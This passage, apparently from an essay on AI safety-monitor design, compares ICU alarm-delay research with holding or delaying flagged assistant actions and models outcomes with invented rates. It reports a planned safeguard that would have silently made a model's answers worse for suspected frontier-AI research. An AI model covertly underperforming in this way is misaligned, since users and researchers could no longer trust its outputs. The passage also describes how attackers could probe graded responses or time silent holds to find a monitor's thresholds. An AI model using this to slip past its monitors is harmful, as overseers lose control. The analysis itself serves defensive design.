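
Hospitals have studied short waits for much longer than AI companies have. In *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009), an observer recorded 1,214 alarms over 200 hours. Staff acted on only 23% of them, and half of all alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. Delaying each alarm by 14 seconds would have removed about half of the alarms that staff did not act on, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) also cites earlier work in which a 6-second delay halved the alarms from pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood.

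Later studies found similar effects. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) simulated alarms on 962 patient records. Lengthening the alarm delay from 15 to 25 seconds and lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% cut alarms by 62%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the delay from that of the lower limit. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten extra seconds of delay would remove at most 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms.

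These three studies calculated the effect from recorded data, so they can't show whether a delay would have hurt anyone. Lansdowne and colleagues warn that longer delays could slow the response to real emergencies. In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (2009), a commentary on the 2009 study, Pierson suggests that a delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once.

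The results don't apply to harms completed during the wait. A hospital monitor keeps reading the patient during the 19 seconds, and if the oxygen level recovers, the problem has usually passed. An agent at the median pace Modgil measured would take about 12 actions in that time, and PocketOS's database was gone in nine seconds. A lower score afterwards would not undo the harm, just as it would not undo the leak of a password.

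Pierson's exception for the worst emergencies carries over to safety monitors. Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues (2015) developed a delay that depends on how far a reading is past its limit. Copying this directly would be a mistake, because a very low oxygen level means a sicker patient, while a very high monitor score means that harm is more likely, not that it would be worse.

### One doubtful turn, held or delayed

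Suppose the employee's request has crossed the threshold once, which makes the probability of harm about 7%. The assistant is ready to send the password instructions and then delete the folder. The monitor can hold both actions for two seconds while a slower check runs. If it waits a turn before intervening, both actions go through.

Both second looks catch 90% of harmful cases. The slower check repeats 20% of false alarms, while the next message brings new evidence and lowers this to 10%. With these invented rates, 1,000 such turns would go as follows:

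| Outcome | Two-second hold | One-turn delay |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful turns whose instructions and deletion go through | 7 | 70 |
| Harmless employees stopped | 186 | 93 |
| Total waiting time for harmless employees | 31 minutes | None |

The delay spares 93 harmless employees a false intervention but releases 63 more harmful turns. Waiting is better only if each of those turns does less harm than about 1.5 false interventions. The loss of a folder that somebody can restore in a few minutes may meet that condition, but the operator also has to count what the employee could do with the contractor's account.

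The monitor can get the new evidence without releasing anything. It holds the instructions and the deletion while the assistant asks for the ticket number, so nothing goes out if the employee never replies. If the answer is as informative as the next message was in the table, the monitor lets only 7 harmful turns through and stops only 93 harmless employees. All 930 harmless employees have to answer a question, but this is still better than the two-second hold if answering burdens each of them less than a tenth as much as a false intervention would.

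### Do partial steps help attackers and annoy everyone else?

Anthropic first planned a safeguard that would make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier AI models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model, and Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, accusing Anthropic of sabotaging others' research. Anthropic apologized and decided to switch models visibly instead. WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

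A refusal is visible too, so the extra risk comes mainly from having several levels of response. An attacker who gets a reminder for one wording and a refusal for another learns which wording scores lower. Using fewer levels reveals less to the attacker. Probing can also cost the attacker money. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but only in the categories where its false-alarm rates are lowest.

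Even a silent hold can reveal a flag, because the attacker can time the reply. If the monitor holds 5.5% of replies for two seconds, it could hold another 5.5% at random, and half of all pauses would then occur without a flag. This would raise the average delay per reply from 0.11 to 0.22 seconds.

The total annoyance a step causes harmless users depends partly on how many of them it reaches. If a two-second pause is a thousandth as annoying as a refusal, pausing 5.5% of replies is as annoying as refusing about one request in 18,000. If a question is a twentieth as annoying as a refusal, asking one in the same 5.5% of cases is as annoying as refusing about one request in 360, which is more than five times Anthropic's refusal rate. The assistant should therefore question only the users who still look suspicious after the second check.
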